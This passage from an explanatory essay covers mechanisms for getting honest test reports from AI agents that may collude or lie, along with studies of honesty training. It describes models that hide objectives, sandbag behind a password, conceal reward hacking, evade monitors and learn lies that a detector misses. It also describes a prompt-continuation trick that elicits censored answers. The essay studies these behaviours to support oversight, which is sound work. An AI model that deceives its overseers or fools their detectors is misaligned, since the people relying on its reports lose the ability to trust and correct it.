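and the expert earns the sum of the same two logarithms. The expert's payment is a pair of ordinary log scores, so it does best by stating its real beliefs. The source earns the improvement that its report made to the prediction. In the example, an expert with no test result of its own starts at 50%, moves to 80% after an honest report, and the source earns 0.19 on average, as before. The target earns nothing in that role, but agents that don't know which role they will have can't afford to be honest only as sources.

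The scoring no longer uses values fixed by assuming that everyone is honest, and this changes the score for a shared lie. If everyone always says "passed", the expert predicts "passed" with certainty before and after the source speaks, so the source scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium and scores higher than any other equilibrium, except those that only relabel the honest reports. Those score the same, because an expert that knows everyone swaps the words can translate them back.

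An expert that knows the make-up of the group can also remove the 62.5% threshold. Suppose half of the possible targets always say "passed", and the expert knows this but expects the source to be honest. The expert puts the probability that the target will say "failed" at 0.25 before the source reports, and at 0.4 after the source reports a failure. A source that saw a failure earns 0.05 on average by reporting it and −0.26 by claiming a pass, so honesty earns more even though only half of the targets are honest. But the expert needs to know how many agents lie and how they lie, which is much of what the principal wanted to find out. And if the expert knows that a particular source inverts its results, it can reverse that source's reports, so the liar earns as much as an honest agent.

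### What the highest-paying equilibrium promises

If honesty is guaranteed to be the highest-scoring equilibrium, agents that can choose an equilibrium together and care only about their scores have no reason to prefer a shared lie. But agents that learn by trial and error may not reach the honest equilibrium. They may settle into always saying "passed", because a single agent that starts telling the truth gains little if the expert has learned to ignore it.

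Outside rewards can also change which equilibrium gives agents the highest total reward. Suppose every agent receives a bonus of 0.8 for saying "passed". Honest agents collect it half the time, so they average 0.19 from their scores and 0.40 from the bonus, or 0.59 in total. If they all always say "passed", they score zero but each receives 0.80. The principal must slightly more than double the scores to make honesty the more rewarding equilibrium. Deterring a lone liar requires no such increase, because an agent that deviates from honest peers already loses 0.83.

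The guarantee also assumes that the agents share the same beliefs about how their answers relate. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt the mechanism for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove a version of the guarantee without it. If the agents' beliefs are independent draws from one population, and there are enough participants and experts, with high probability no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by being dishonest.

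The group sizes in that theorem are large. In the example with two possible answers, suppose the agents' probabilities for any answer differ by at most a factor of 1.2. By the formula, nearly 700 participants and as many experts are enough to limit the possible gain from lying to less than 0.1 with 95% confidence. Smaller groups may do just as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Independence is also doubtful when a few companies train most of the models on similar data.

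### When only some agents collude

All these results assume the agents can choose between honesty and lying. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) studies groups in which some agents always report honestly and the rest may form a coalition. The principal knows how large the coalition might be but not who belongs to it.

The running example concerns customers of a plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%, and customers initially think the plumber is 80% likely to be good. Each customer reports "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" and is paid according to that report and how many of the others said "satisfied". The designer uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the cheapest payments that meet a list of requirements. One requirement is that honesty must earn more than lying by at least a set margin, large enough to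 cover whatever an agent could gain elsewhere by lying.

If collusion isn't a concern, the cheapest scheme pays an agent only when everyone agrees. It is also an invitation to collude, since agents that always give the same answer always collect. To prevent this, the designer adds a requirement that honesty must be better for a coalition member whatever the other members report. With four customers, two of whom may collude, these payments meet it with a margin of 1:

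| Customer's report | No other says "satisfied" | One does | Two do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dissatisfied" | 1.575 | 3.575 | 0 | 0 |
| "Satisfied" | 0 | 0 | 2.203 | 0.943 |

Suppose Alice is in the coalition and was satisfied. If her partner says "dissatisfied", she expects a score of 1.715 for telling the truth and 0.715 for lying. If her partner says "satisfied", she expects 1.138 for telling the truth and 0.138 for lying. Her expected score is 1 higher for the truth in both cases, so her partner can't make lying worthwhile.

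The principal does not need to identify the honest reports, because the payments depend only on the total count. Alice knows that the count includes two honest customers, and she can infer from her own experience what they probably said. Her partner can shift the count by one, but the payments favour the truth in both cases.

However, Jurca and Faltings prove that if a coalition includes more than half of the agents, no payments can make honesty best for every member whatever the other members do. The colluders can then submit enough false reports to offset any pattern in the honest ones. The three strategic agents out of five exceed this limit.

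Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with groups of 5 to 25 agents to see what protection costs below the limit. Protection added almost nothing to the cost when less than a third of the agents colluded, but beyond that the cost rose exponentially. In over 95% of the problems, they found payments that resisted the largest coalition the theorem allows. A principal with a two-thirds honest group can therefore expect cheap protection if the model's demanding assumptions hold. Everyone must know the probabilities and start with the same beliefs, each report must have only two possible values, and agents must not randomise.

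A weaker goal is to ensure only that no shared lie is an equilibrium for the coalition. For groups of four, Jurca and Faltings propose paying the three agents who agree when exactly three reports match, and paying all four a tiny amount when every report matches. They claim that honesty is then the only equilibrium even if three of the four collude. The payments don't support this claim. Suppose three colluders always report "dissatisfied". When the honest agent reports "satisfied", each colluder gets the main payment, and one who switched would create a two-two split and get nothing. When the honest agent also reports "dissatisfied", each colluder gets the tiny payment, and one who switched would again get nothing. The lie is therefore stable and profitable for the three colluders. It isn't an equilibrium among four strategic agents, because the fourth would join in, but an agent committed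 to honesty wouldn't. The results on coalitions of up to half the group don't depend on this claim.

One owner may also control several of the reporting agents, as when an online seller reviews its own product from many accounts. The owner then cares only about the total payment and will accept a loss on one account to gain more on another. Jurca and Faltings show that a single honest report can be enough even in this case. They set the payments so that the owner's total equals a proper score for predicting the one honest report. The owner does best by submitting the true number of positive and negative results. It may assign them to the wrong accounts, but the principal still gets the right count. The payments can be very large, and their cost grows exponentially once the owner controls more than half of the reports. The design also assumes that the principal knows how many reports the owner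 controls, because an owner with fewer reports has seen fewer results and may profit by lying.

All of these schemes except the one for a single owner fail if agents can compare results before reporting. Jurca and Faltings prove that if an agent knows what all the others will say, no payment rule can strictly reward honesty. Once the other reports are fixed, either "passed" or "failed" pays more, or both pay the same, regardless of the agent's own result. A company that lets its agents discuss their findings first may therefore be unable to pay them for honesty.

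### Using reports known to be honest

Jurca and Faltings (2005) assumed that the principal could buy some trusted reports, which come from an independent authority and are known to be true. If the principal scores an agent only against trusted reports, the agent does best by being honest, whatever the other agents do. Trusted reports are expensive, so Jurca and Faltings looked for the lowest probability of using one at which no lying equilibrium pays as much as honesty. With two kinds of product and 10% noise in what agents observe, that probability was mostly between 60% and 80%. The range includes the 62.5% from the example, for a similar reason. The scores assume that peers are honest, and an agent can safely act on that assumption when its chance of being scored against an honest peer is high enough.

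The principal can score many other reports against one trusted report, an advantage that an anonymous honest agent lacks. If each trusted report serves for a hundred agents, the principal has to buy very few. But agents must wait to be paid until all the reports are in, and a trusted report goes out of date if the product changes.

A company that knows which of its five agents is honesty-trained can likewise score the other four, strategic agents only against that agent's report. Each of the four then loses 0.83 on average by reporting a failure as a pass, even if the other three have agreed to lie. The honest agent tested only one unit, and its result matches each other agent's result 80% of the time, but the scores already account for that. The strategic agents could defeat the scheme by learning the honest agent's result before they report, so the company must keep it from them.

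## Theory: what can be inferred when reports cannot be rewarded

An agent from another maker may want nothing that the company can give or withhold, in which case its reports are cheap talk. The company may also be unable to commit to a mechanism like Dutta and Sen's, which can require it to ship a failed product when the announcements conflict. It can then only read the reports, infer what they imply, and choose the option that looks best.

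### What a biased agent can still reveal

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse one informed sender and one receiver who acts on the sender's message. For example, an agent has studied a product's reliability and knows the right size for the first batch, as a percentage of factory capacity. The company chooses the batch size after hearing from the agent, and beforehand it considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely to be right. The company wants the right size, but the agent wants a batch 10 percentage points larger. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual size and the size it wants.

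If the company believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 points to each, so the company can't believe them. In equilibrium the agent reveals only which of several ranges the figure lies in. In this example it can credibly say "30 or less" or "more than 30", and the company produces 15% or 65%, the middle of the range. An agent whose figure is exactly 30 wants 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so either message suits it equally. Agents with lower figures prefer 15 and agents with higher ones prefer 65, so no agent gains by naming the wrong range.

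Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides from MIT, derives the general pattern for this kind of example. If b is the agent's bias and θₙ the boundary at the top of range n, then

$$\theta_{n+1} - \theta_n = (\theta_n - \theta_{n-1}) + 4b$$

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. With a bias of 5 points, three ranges fit, about 13, 33 and 53 points wide. With a bias of 25 or more, only one range fits, so the agent can't tell the company anything. At every level of bias there is also an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the company ignores them.

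In the safety test, babbling is the only equilibrium for a purely strategic agent, which wants the product shipped whatever the result.

The company may still get an answer by asking a different question. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller knows the quality of two goods and wants to sell one, but doesn't care which. If the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller would gain nothing by naming the worse one. The company could likewise ask which of two products did better in testing. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A partially honest agent would be more dependable here, provided it didn't mind which product the company chose.

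### Why strategic agents imitate honest ones

Now suppose the company thinks a single agent is honest with probability p, and otherwise always says "passed". Let q be the probability of a pass before the agent reports. Only an honest agent ever says "failed", so that report is conclusive. After a report of "passed", the probability of a pass is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

With q = 0.5 and p = 0.4, this probability is 0.625. If the company knew the agent was strategic, the probability would stay at 0.5. So a company that ships at 0.6 or above would ship a failed product only because the agent might have been honest. The strategic agent gains by using the same words an honest agent would use after a pass, because any message that honest agents never send would reveal that it is strategic.

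Raising p makes lies rarer but more convincing. At p = 0.9, a failed product gets a false "passed" only 10% of the time instead of 60%, but a company that hears "passed" puts the probability of a pass at 0.91. At p = 0.01, a "passed" report raises that probability only from 0.5 to 0.5025. Dutta and Sen's mechanism works with any positive chance of honesty, but a company that can only draw inferences from reports learns very little when that chance is small.

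A small chance of honesty matters more when the agent's interests partly match the company's. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) adds a small probability that the sender always tells the truth and another that the receiver takes every message at face value. It considers equilibria in which a strategic sender with a higher figure never makes a lower claim. As the two probabilities shrink to zero, these equilibria approach ones in which a sender with the lowest figure does at least as well as it would if it could prove that figure.

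Babbling fails this condition in the batch example. The company would produce 50%, but an agent whose figure is 0 wants 10%, so it would rather prove its figure and have the company produce nothing. With two ranges, the company produces 15% for that agent, which is closer to 10% than 0% is, so the condition holds. Only the most informative equilibrium satisfies the condition here.

Evidence that the agent can't forge would help the company much more. Suppose agents can prove that their figure is at least as high as they claim. An agent at 100 will do so to avoid being grouped with agents that have lower figures. The agents just below it then have the same reason to prove theirs, and so on down, until the company can infer that an agent offering no proof has the lowest figure. Chen and colleagues point out that proof has this effect only in the direction agents want to exaggerate. Letting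 them prove that a figure is no higher than they claim adds no new equilibria. The company should therefore ask for proof of a pass, which a strategic agent will supply if it exists.

### When lying is costly

An agent may also dislike lying without being fully honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender whose cost of lying rises ever faster with the size of the lie. This cost could come from audits, the work of falsifying records or an aversion to lying, so the model could describe an agent whose honesty training only partly succeeded.

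In the batch example, suppose an exaggeration lowers the agent's payoff as much as a batch that misses its wishes by the same amount. In the solution of Kartik's equations, most agents then overstate their figure by almost exactly 10 points. An agent at 50 claims 60, and the company subtracts 10 and produces 50%. Agents above about 86 all claim 100, since they can't claim more, and the company produces 93% for each of them. The company therefore learns the exact figure in most cases, whereas cheap talk would have told it only which of two ranges the figure was in. Kartik proves that some agents at the top make the same claim as each other however much lying lowers their payoff, but in the limit of very large losses nearly everyone tells the truth.

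The agent at 50 loses something by lying and doesn't change the company's decision, but it would lose more by being honest. If it said 50, the company would subtract 10 and produce 40%. An honesty-trained agent in a group of exaggerators has the same problem. The company can't tell it apart from the others, so it discounts every report and is misled by the accurate one.

Eilat and Neeman (2023) separate lying from deception because whether a statement deceives depends on what the receiver expected to hear. The agent that claims 60 is dishonest, but it doesn't deceive the company. Training that penalises false statements and training that penalises false impressions would push this agent in different directions, at least until the company's expectations changed.

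The safety test allows only two reports, so the agent can't exaggerate a little. After a failure, it reports "passed" if its gain from shipping outweighs its aversion to lying. The probability p is then the chance that its aversion to lying outweighs that gain, so p falls as the gain grows.

### Building and spending a reputation

An agent that expects more work has another reason to tell the truth. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through conduct. Giving accurate and valuable information builds a reputation, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. Sobel also describes when someone benefits from exploiting that reputation.

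A strategic agent will lie when the gain is greater than the future work it expects to lose. Suppose each future job is worth 1 point to the agent, and after every job there is a 90% chance of another. The agent can expect 0.9/0.1 = 9 more jobs, and it loses them all if the company catches it lying. If the company catches every lie, the agent will lie to gain 20 points but not to gain 5. If the company catches only one lie in four, the expected loss is 2.25 points, so the agent will lie to gain 5 as well. If the agent knows a job is its last, it will lie for any gain.

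A good record on small jobs is therefore weak evidence about a large one. If strategic agents always tell the truth when little is at stake, their records look exactly like those of honest agents, and the company learns nothing from them. If they instead report a failure truthfully half the time, three truthfully reported failures raise p from 0.4 to 0.84. But that record also makes a later lie more persuasive. If the agent then says "passed" on a final job, where a strategic agent would certainly lie about a failure, the company puts the probability of a pass at 0.86, compared with 0.625 without the record.

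People do protect their credibility in this way. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders with private information in an experimental investment game passed up potentially profitable chances to advise investing. But this honesty depends on incentives and may end when they do. An agent that expects its maker to replace it next week has little future work to protect. The company can make reputation more effective by keeping the value of any single lie below the value of continued employment, for instance by not letting one report decide a very large order.

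### Several reports and shared failures

With several agents, the company can look for agreement. Suppose k agents have read the same log and all say "passed". If the product passed, they were bound to agree. If it failed, they agree only if none of them is honest, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ when honesty is independent from one agent to the next. The probability of a pass is then

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^k}$$

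With q = 0.5 and p = 0.4, five unanimous reports of "passed" raise the probability of a pass to 0.93. The company can also ask one agent at a time and stop at the first "failed". Le Quement describes people who do this with experts, seeking second and third opinions in the hope of finding a truthful one. After a failed test, the company would need to ask 2.5 agents on average to find an honest one. To be at least 95% sure of a pass, it would need the first six agents to all say "passed".

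These numbers assume that each agent's honesty is independent of the others'. If the five agents are copies of one model, either all of them are honest or none is. A false "passed" from one then guarantees a false "passed" from the rest, so five reports give 0.625, the same as one. Real groups may fall between these two cases. In the table, r is the probability that a single draw decides honesty for the whole group. Otherwise, each agent's honesty is drawn independently.

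| Unanimous "passed" reports | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

With even a 10% chance of shared failure, the company can never be more than 94% sure, however many agents it asks. After the first few reports, reducing r helps more than adding agents.

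AISI leaves open what independence should mean for AI models. In this formula, it means that after a failed test, one agent's lie must not make another agent's lie more likely. Agents from one maker could easily violate this condition. If honesty training taught a model to report what a human reviewer would conclude, every copy learned the same thing. Measuring how often each agent lies doesn't show whether the condition holds, because five copies that each lie in 60% of cases may all lie in the same 60%.

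### One dissenting report

Under the same assumptions, a single report of "failed" proves that the product failed, because strategic agents never say it and honest agents say it only after a failure. If the company also knows that at least one agent is honest, a unanimous "passed" proves that the product passed, since the honest agent would have reported a failure. In that case, the company should ship only if every agent says "passed". In the original group of five, this rule gives the right answer even though the majority is wrong. With one honest agent in a group of fifty, the rule would still stop a failed product if the other forty-nine said "passed".

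The rule is useful even when the company isn't certain that any agent is honest. With five agents, each independently honest with probability 0.4, the rule catches 92% of failed products. A majority vote catches only 32%, because it needs three honest agents.

Under a veto, a strategic agent also gains nothing by saying "passed" after a failure if it expects another agent to say "failed". Wolitzky gives a more general version, in which the receiver responds to any disagreement with the action that all the senders like least, which here is holding the product back. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium even if every sender is strategic. But as under the matching rule, agents can defeat this by switching their reports together.

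The rule fails when an agent wrongly reports a failure. A competitor might pay one agent to say "failed", or an honest agent might misread the log. An agent might also do it to protect its reputation. If the company distrusts agents that often say "passed", an agent that shares the company's aims but isn't strictly honest may report a false failure so that the company will believe it later, when more is at stake.

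The table gives the probability of a pass after two possible splits among five agents. In every row, each agent is honest with probability 0.4, and the company starts at q = 0.5.

| What the other 60% do | Four "passed", one "failed" | Three "passed", two "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| All always say "passed" | 0 | 0 |
| 55% always say "passed", 5% always say "failed" | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 30% always say "passed", 30% always say "failed" | 0.93 | 0.70 |

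If any given agent has a 5% chance of being a false dissenter, a lone dissent no longer proves the majority wrong and is about as likely to be false as true. If lies are equally likely in both directions, the majority is probably right again. The company therefore can't interpret a three-to-two split without knowing which agents might want to mislead it and in which direction.

The company could instead repeat the test whenever an agent objects. With the proportions in the middle row, 95% of failed products would draw at least one objection, and the company would have to retest 23% of good ones. An opponent that controls an agent could still force a retest every time, but it could no longer block a good product with a single objection.

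### When agents report to one another

So far every agent has reported directly to the company. In practice, agents often pass results to other agents, so a liar can tell different agents different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

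Three agents can't meet these conditions if one may be faulty. Suppose a testing agent tells a release agent and a support agent whether the product passed, and those two compare what they heard. The release agent hears "failed" from the tester, while the support agent claims to have heard "passed". There are two explanations:

- The tester is reliable and told both agents "failed", and the support agent is lying. The release agent must then act on "failed".
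- The tester is faulty and told the two agents different things, and the support agent is repeating accurately what it heard.

The release agent can't distinguish these cases, so it must act on "failed" in both. By the same reasoning, a support agent that hears "passed" must always act on "passed". In the second case, two reliable agents therefore act on different results.

Lamport and colleagues extend this argument to larger groups. If 3f agents could tolerate f faulty ones, three agents could each simulate a third of that group and so tolerate one faulty member, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones, so tolerating three takes at least ten agents.

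Four agents are enough to tolerate one faulty member. The tester sends its result to the other three, each of them relays what it heard to the other two, and each acts on the majority of the three values it has. If the tester is reliable, each reliable agent has at least two true values, so one false relay cannot change the majority. If the tester is faulty, the other three are reliable and end up with the same three values, so they reach the same decision. Tolerating more faulty agents takes more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages rises from 9 for four agents with one faulty member to 156 for seven with two.

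Digital signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement. If nobody can forge or alter a reliable agent's signed message, and anyone can verify the signature, the support agent can't misquote the tester. A tester that signs both "failed" and "passed" is caught when the other two compare messages, and both can then follow the same fixed rule, such as holding the product back. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures allow the reliable agents to agree however many agents are faulty. A shared record that everyone reads would also prevent an agent from telling different agents different things.

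Both guarantees assume that reliable agents follow the procedure exactly, which language models may not do. In an experiment in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups often failed to agree even when no member was faulty.

Agreement also doesn't make a result true. If a strategic tester signs "passed" after a failure and sends it to everyone, the other agents will agree on "passed", as the procedure requires. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit for computer systems, where a faulty input device may supply a meaningless value and the procedure ensures only that all the processors use the same value. They call an agent loyal if it follows the procedure, which a strategic agent can do while lying about the test. If the five agents in the original group exchanged their reports this way, each would have the same five answers, three of them false, and they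 would still ship the product by majority vote.

For important data, Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate input devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. The company could similarly run several separate tests, as long as the strategic agents don't control most of them.

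## Training a single model to be honest

The company's inferences from cheap talk depended on p, the probability that an agent is honest. A maker that calls its agent honesty-trained is claiming that p is high. Whether that is true depends on what the agent learned in training and how far it generalizes beyond the training examples. The payment schemes described earlier work only while the principal keeps paying. Friedl and colleagues point out that training has a more ambitious aim, to produce an agent that answers honestly when asked, even if honesty earns it nothing.

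### Learning to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors and then tested whether it would also admit to hidden objectives. In each training example for their method, self-report fine-tuning, a user asks a school-level question, the model answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers used 385 questions from 12 subjects, each once with a correct answer and once with a false one, for a total of 770 conversations. The model learns from both of its replies, so the training teaches it to make some mistakes as well as to admit them.

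The test is very different. The model works on a task for 20 to 150 turns, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference. Its system prompt contains a hidden objective, such as using only one airline even though that costs far more, and an instruction to keep the objective secret. Afterwards, an interrogator asks whether the model has hidden goals. GPT-4.1 always denied having any before the training and nearly always admitted it afterwards. The trained model confessed to a nonexistent objective at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

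Two variations show what the model has to learn for this to work. In one, it learned to admit errors that the researchers had written into the conversation, but not to make them itself. Questioning then recovered no details of the hidden objective on any task. The other variation used very hard exam questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Because the model believes such an answer, it is being honest when it says the answer is true. Training it to say this preserved much of the effect, while training it to call the answer false removed most of it. Developers who train honesty from an answer key should therefore probably leave out questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

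The training changed only what the model said when questioned. The model still completed its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. It also confessed to objectives it had failed to achieve, so its confessions reflected what it had been told to do more than what it had done. A company could use this training to learn that an agent has a conflict of interest, but only if the company questions the agent.

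Some of the confessions may also reflect disobedience. Admitting the objective violates the system prompt's instruction to keep it secret, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was not the main cause. They also note that the hidden objective was written in the prompt, where the model could read it. A model that acquired an objective during training might not be able to describe it.

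### Lies with different causes

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, addresses that concern in three of its five settings by using models trained to lie. It compared many ways of making a model honest without using any examples from the five settings. This restriction matters because a principal most needs honesty on questions it can't check, and it has no correct answers to those questions to train on.

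| Setting | What the model misreports | Why it does so | Honesty reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Facts it gives correctly when asked neutrally | Its assigned role gives it a reason to lie | About 80% or more |
| Harm pressure | Answers to multiple-choice questions | The user reveals a harmful purpose | About 80% or more |
| Secret constraint | Whether it received a coded instruction | Training to follow such instructions and deny it | About 80% or more |
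| Password lock | Answers to maths problems | Training to do badly unless the prompt contains a password | 58% of its unlocked performance |
| Hidden goal | Its aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score answers during training | Training to pursue this aim and conceal it | 36%, from training alone |

The most effective training used about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception, such as one that tells a car-repair adviser to play down dangerous faults. In the training examples, the model either reveals these instructions when asked about them or admits that an earlier answer was a lie. This training raised average honesty across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Training on computer code, ordinary instructions or web text did much less, so forgetting how they had learned to lie doesn't fully explain the models' improvement.

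Adding a prompt that announced an honest-only mode raised the average to 65%, so about a third of the total gain came from the prompt rather than from training.

These averages don't estimate how often an agent would lie in ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues chose questions on which the models often lie. In the harm-pressure setting, they kept only questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly in a neutral context and incorrectly for a user with harmful intentions, so its honesty started at zero. They also forced it to answer where it would often have refused. The training examples resemble the MASK benchmark, which weakens the good result on MASK as evidence of general honesty. Training helped least in the hidden-goal setting, which is the closest to a strategic agent that conceals its motives. It still did much better there than a prompt, which reached only 10%.

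Asking the same question several times can partly make up for incomplete training. In the hidden-goal setting, the model answered each question four times with an honesty prompt. At least one of the four answers was honest about as often as a single answer from the best method was. To benefit from this, the company would need a way to tell which answers are honest.

Wang and colleagues also had the models judge whether their own statements were false. They scored these judgments by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models averaged 0.82 without honesty training and reached 0.88 with training and a prompt. So a model that has learned to lie about something can often still recognise the lie when somebody quotes it in a new conversation. A company could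 therefore check an agent's report by showing it to a fresh copy of the same agent. But nobody had trained these models to defend their lies consistently across conversations, as a strategic agent might.

### Models trained to censor

Researchers who train a model to lie may produce a kind of lying that is unusually easy to remove. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoids this problem by testing models whose developers had already trained them to withhold information. The Chinese Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have learned at least some of the facts.

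The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that one Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To establish what a good answer would contain, they asked an uncensored model each question 20 times and kept the facts that appeared in at least three of its replies and that another model confirmed. They then counted how many of these 1,500-plus facts each response mentioned or contradicted.

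Three methods increased truthful answers most reliably. One was fine-tuning on honesty examples unrelated to the censored subjects, in formats similar to Wang and colleagues'. The other two, which did not change the model's weights, were showing the model 16 examples of truthful answers first, and removing the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant so that the model continued a text instead. In one such text, a "Chinese AI" has given an evasive answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer. The strongest methods that need no access to a model's weights also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

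Honesty training can counteract another developer's training, but no method removed all the false answers, so an agent that has had both may still lie about the subjects its original developer cared about. In the safety test, that developer might be a competitor or the product's own supplier.

The censored models were good at recognising their own falsehoods. When the researchers asked a model to classify its own responses, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This makes showing a report to a fresh copy of the model a more credible approach, because the lying came from commercial training rather than training designed for an experiment.

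### Giving the honest report separately

An agent may have a reason to hide its faults if admitting them could lower its task reward. For example, if it earns a point when a grader accepts its work but loses the point if it then admits to cheating, reward-based training would teach it to keep quiet. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) addressed this by training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, separately from the task. An agent that has cheated therefore keeps its point whatever it confesses, and earns more only if its confession is honest. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) report in *Split Personality Training* that the confessions rarely omitted misbehaviour.

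The main answer can still be false, so a company using such an agent has to read the confession as well. Graders also have to judge during training whether each confession is honest. If they overlook a kind of cheating, a confession that omits it gets the same reward as a complete one, and the agent may learn to confess only what graders can find.

Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its work, so in principle it could make the model worse at its tasks. Dietz and colleagues keep the two apart. They put the honesty training into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a program can switch on and off. The procedure has four steps:

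1. The model does its task with the adapter off, exactly as it would have done without the training.
2. The program switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the response, for example for flattery or fabricated statistics.
3. The model, now with what Dietz and colleagues call an honest persona, writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".
4. The program removes the review from the conversation, so the main model never sees it.

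To create training examples, a stronger model wrote tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one encouraging a particular fault. The model in training responded under one of the two prompts. The stronger model, which had access to the differences between responses under the two prompts, then wrote the review the persona should learn to give. After filtering, Dietz and colleagues had 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 kinds of fault.

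Their main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B with a hidden goal like the one in Wang and colleagues' study. Its trainers had taught it to exploit made-up preferences of a reward model, such as a preference for unnecessary population figures, and never to admit doing so. Half of the responses in the test exploited one of these preferences.

| Who reviews the responses | Exploiting responses detected | Clean responses passed |
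|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model itself, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model had no training as a reviewer, so the gap between 46% and 97% may partly come from practice at reviewing. The written reviews are better evidence that the persona used inside knowledge, because they often name the specific preference that the response exploited. An outsider could not know that preference, since the researchers had invented it. When Dietz and colleagues removed all training examples about gaming rewards and about flattery, overall accuracy stayed at 96%. However, they trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of two to four review instructions.

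Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained an honest persona into a model's ordinary weights, which worked no better than standard honesty training. The persona still lied sometimes, and the training also made the normal assistant more honest, so the two never fully separated. An adapter keeps the training from affecting the main model, but the persona can still pick up the main model's behavior.

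If a company with five agents uses a separate channel for reviews, it should base its decision on the review rather than the main agent's answer, because the main agent remains strategic and may still answer "passed". The company can do this only if it controls the agent's weights or trusts the maker to run the adapter as promised.

### Training with a lie detector

All of these methods need examples of honest behaviour that somebody has checked. A lie detector could extend a few such checks to many more responses, but a model might learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured when each outcome occurs.

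Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 situations, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. They then simulated reviewers who prefer a convincing lie unless the detector flags it. The truth was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1.

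Let t be the detector's hit rate, the share of lies that it catches. A model that lied at random would average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

points, compared with 1 point for the truth. Random lying therefore pays only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. In the experiment, though, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became overwhelmingly deceptive at hit rates of up to about 70%. Its lies weren't random, because it had learned which ones the detector would miss. With a hit rate of 57%, 93% of its responses were lies, almost all of them below the detector's threshold. With a hit rate of 95%, only 8% were lies.

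The training method made a large difference to how often models lied. The deceptive models were trained with GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from their scores, so it can discover lies that succeed. Under DPO, a model learns from a fixed set of response pairs and never tries out its own. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic hit rates. They seemed to learn how often reviewers preferred lies overall, but not how to tailor their lies to the detector.

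GRPO also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, which here was mostly honest. With a hit rate of about 70%, a strong penalty kept the trained model honest. With a weak penalty, about 90% of its responses were undetected lies, and with the weakest penalty, they all followed one stock pattern that began by claiming to respond with caution. With a hit rate near 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

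Two makers could therefore both truthfully say they trained their agents with a lie detector, even if one agent is honest and the other lies almost all the time. A buyer would need to know the detector's hit rate, the training method and the penalty. Cundy and Gleave advise a hit rate above 90% on the kind of material the model will handle. Their numbers come from one dataset and small models that were fairly honest to begin with. More capable systems could be harder to train safely, since a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same hit rate.

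### Detectors and unfamiliar lies

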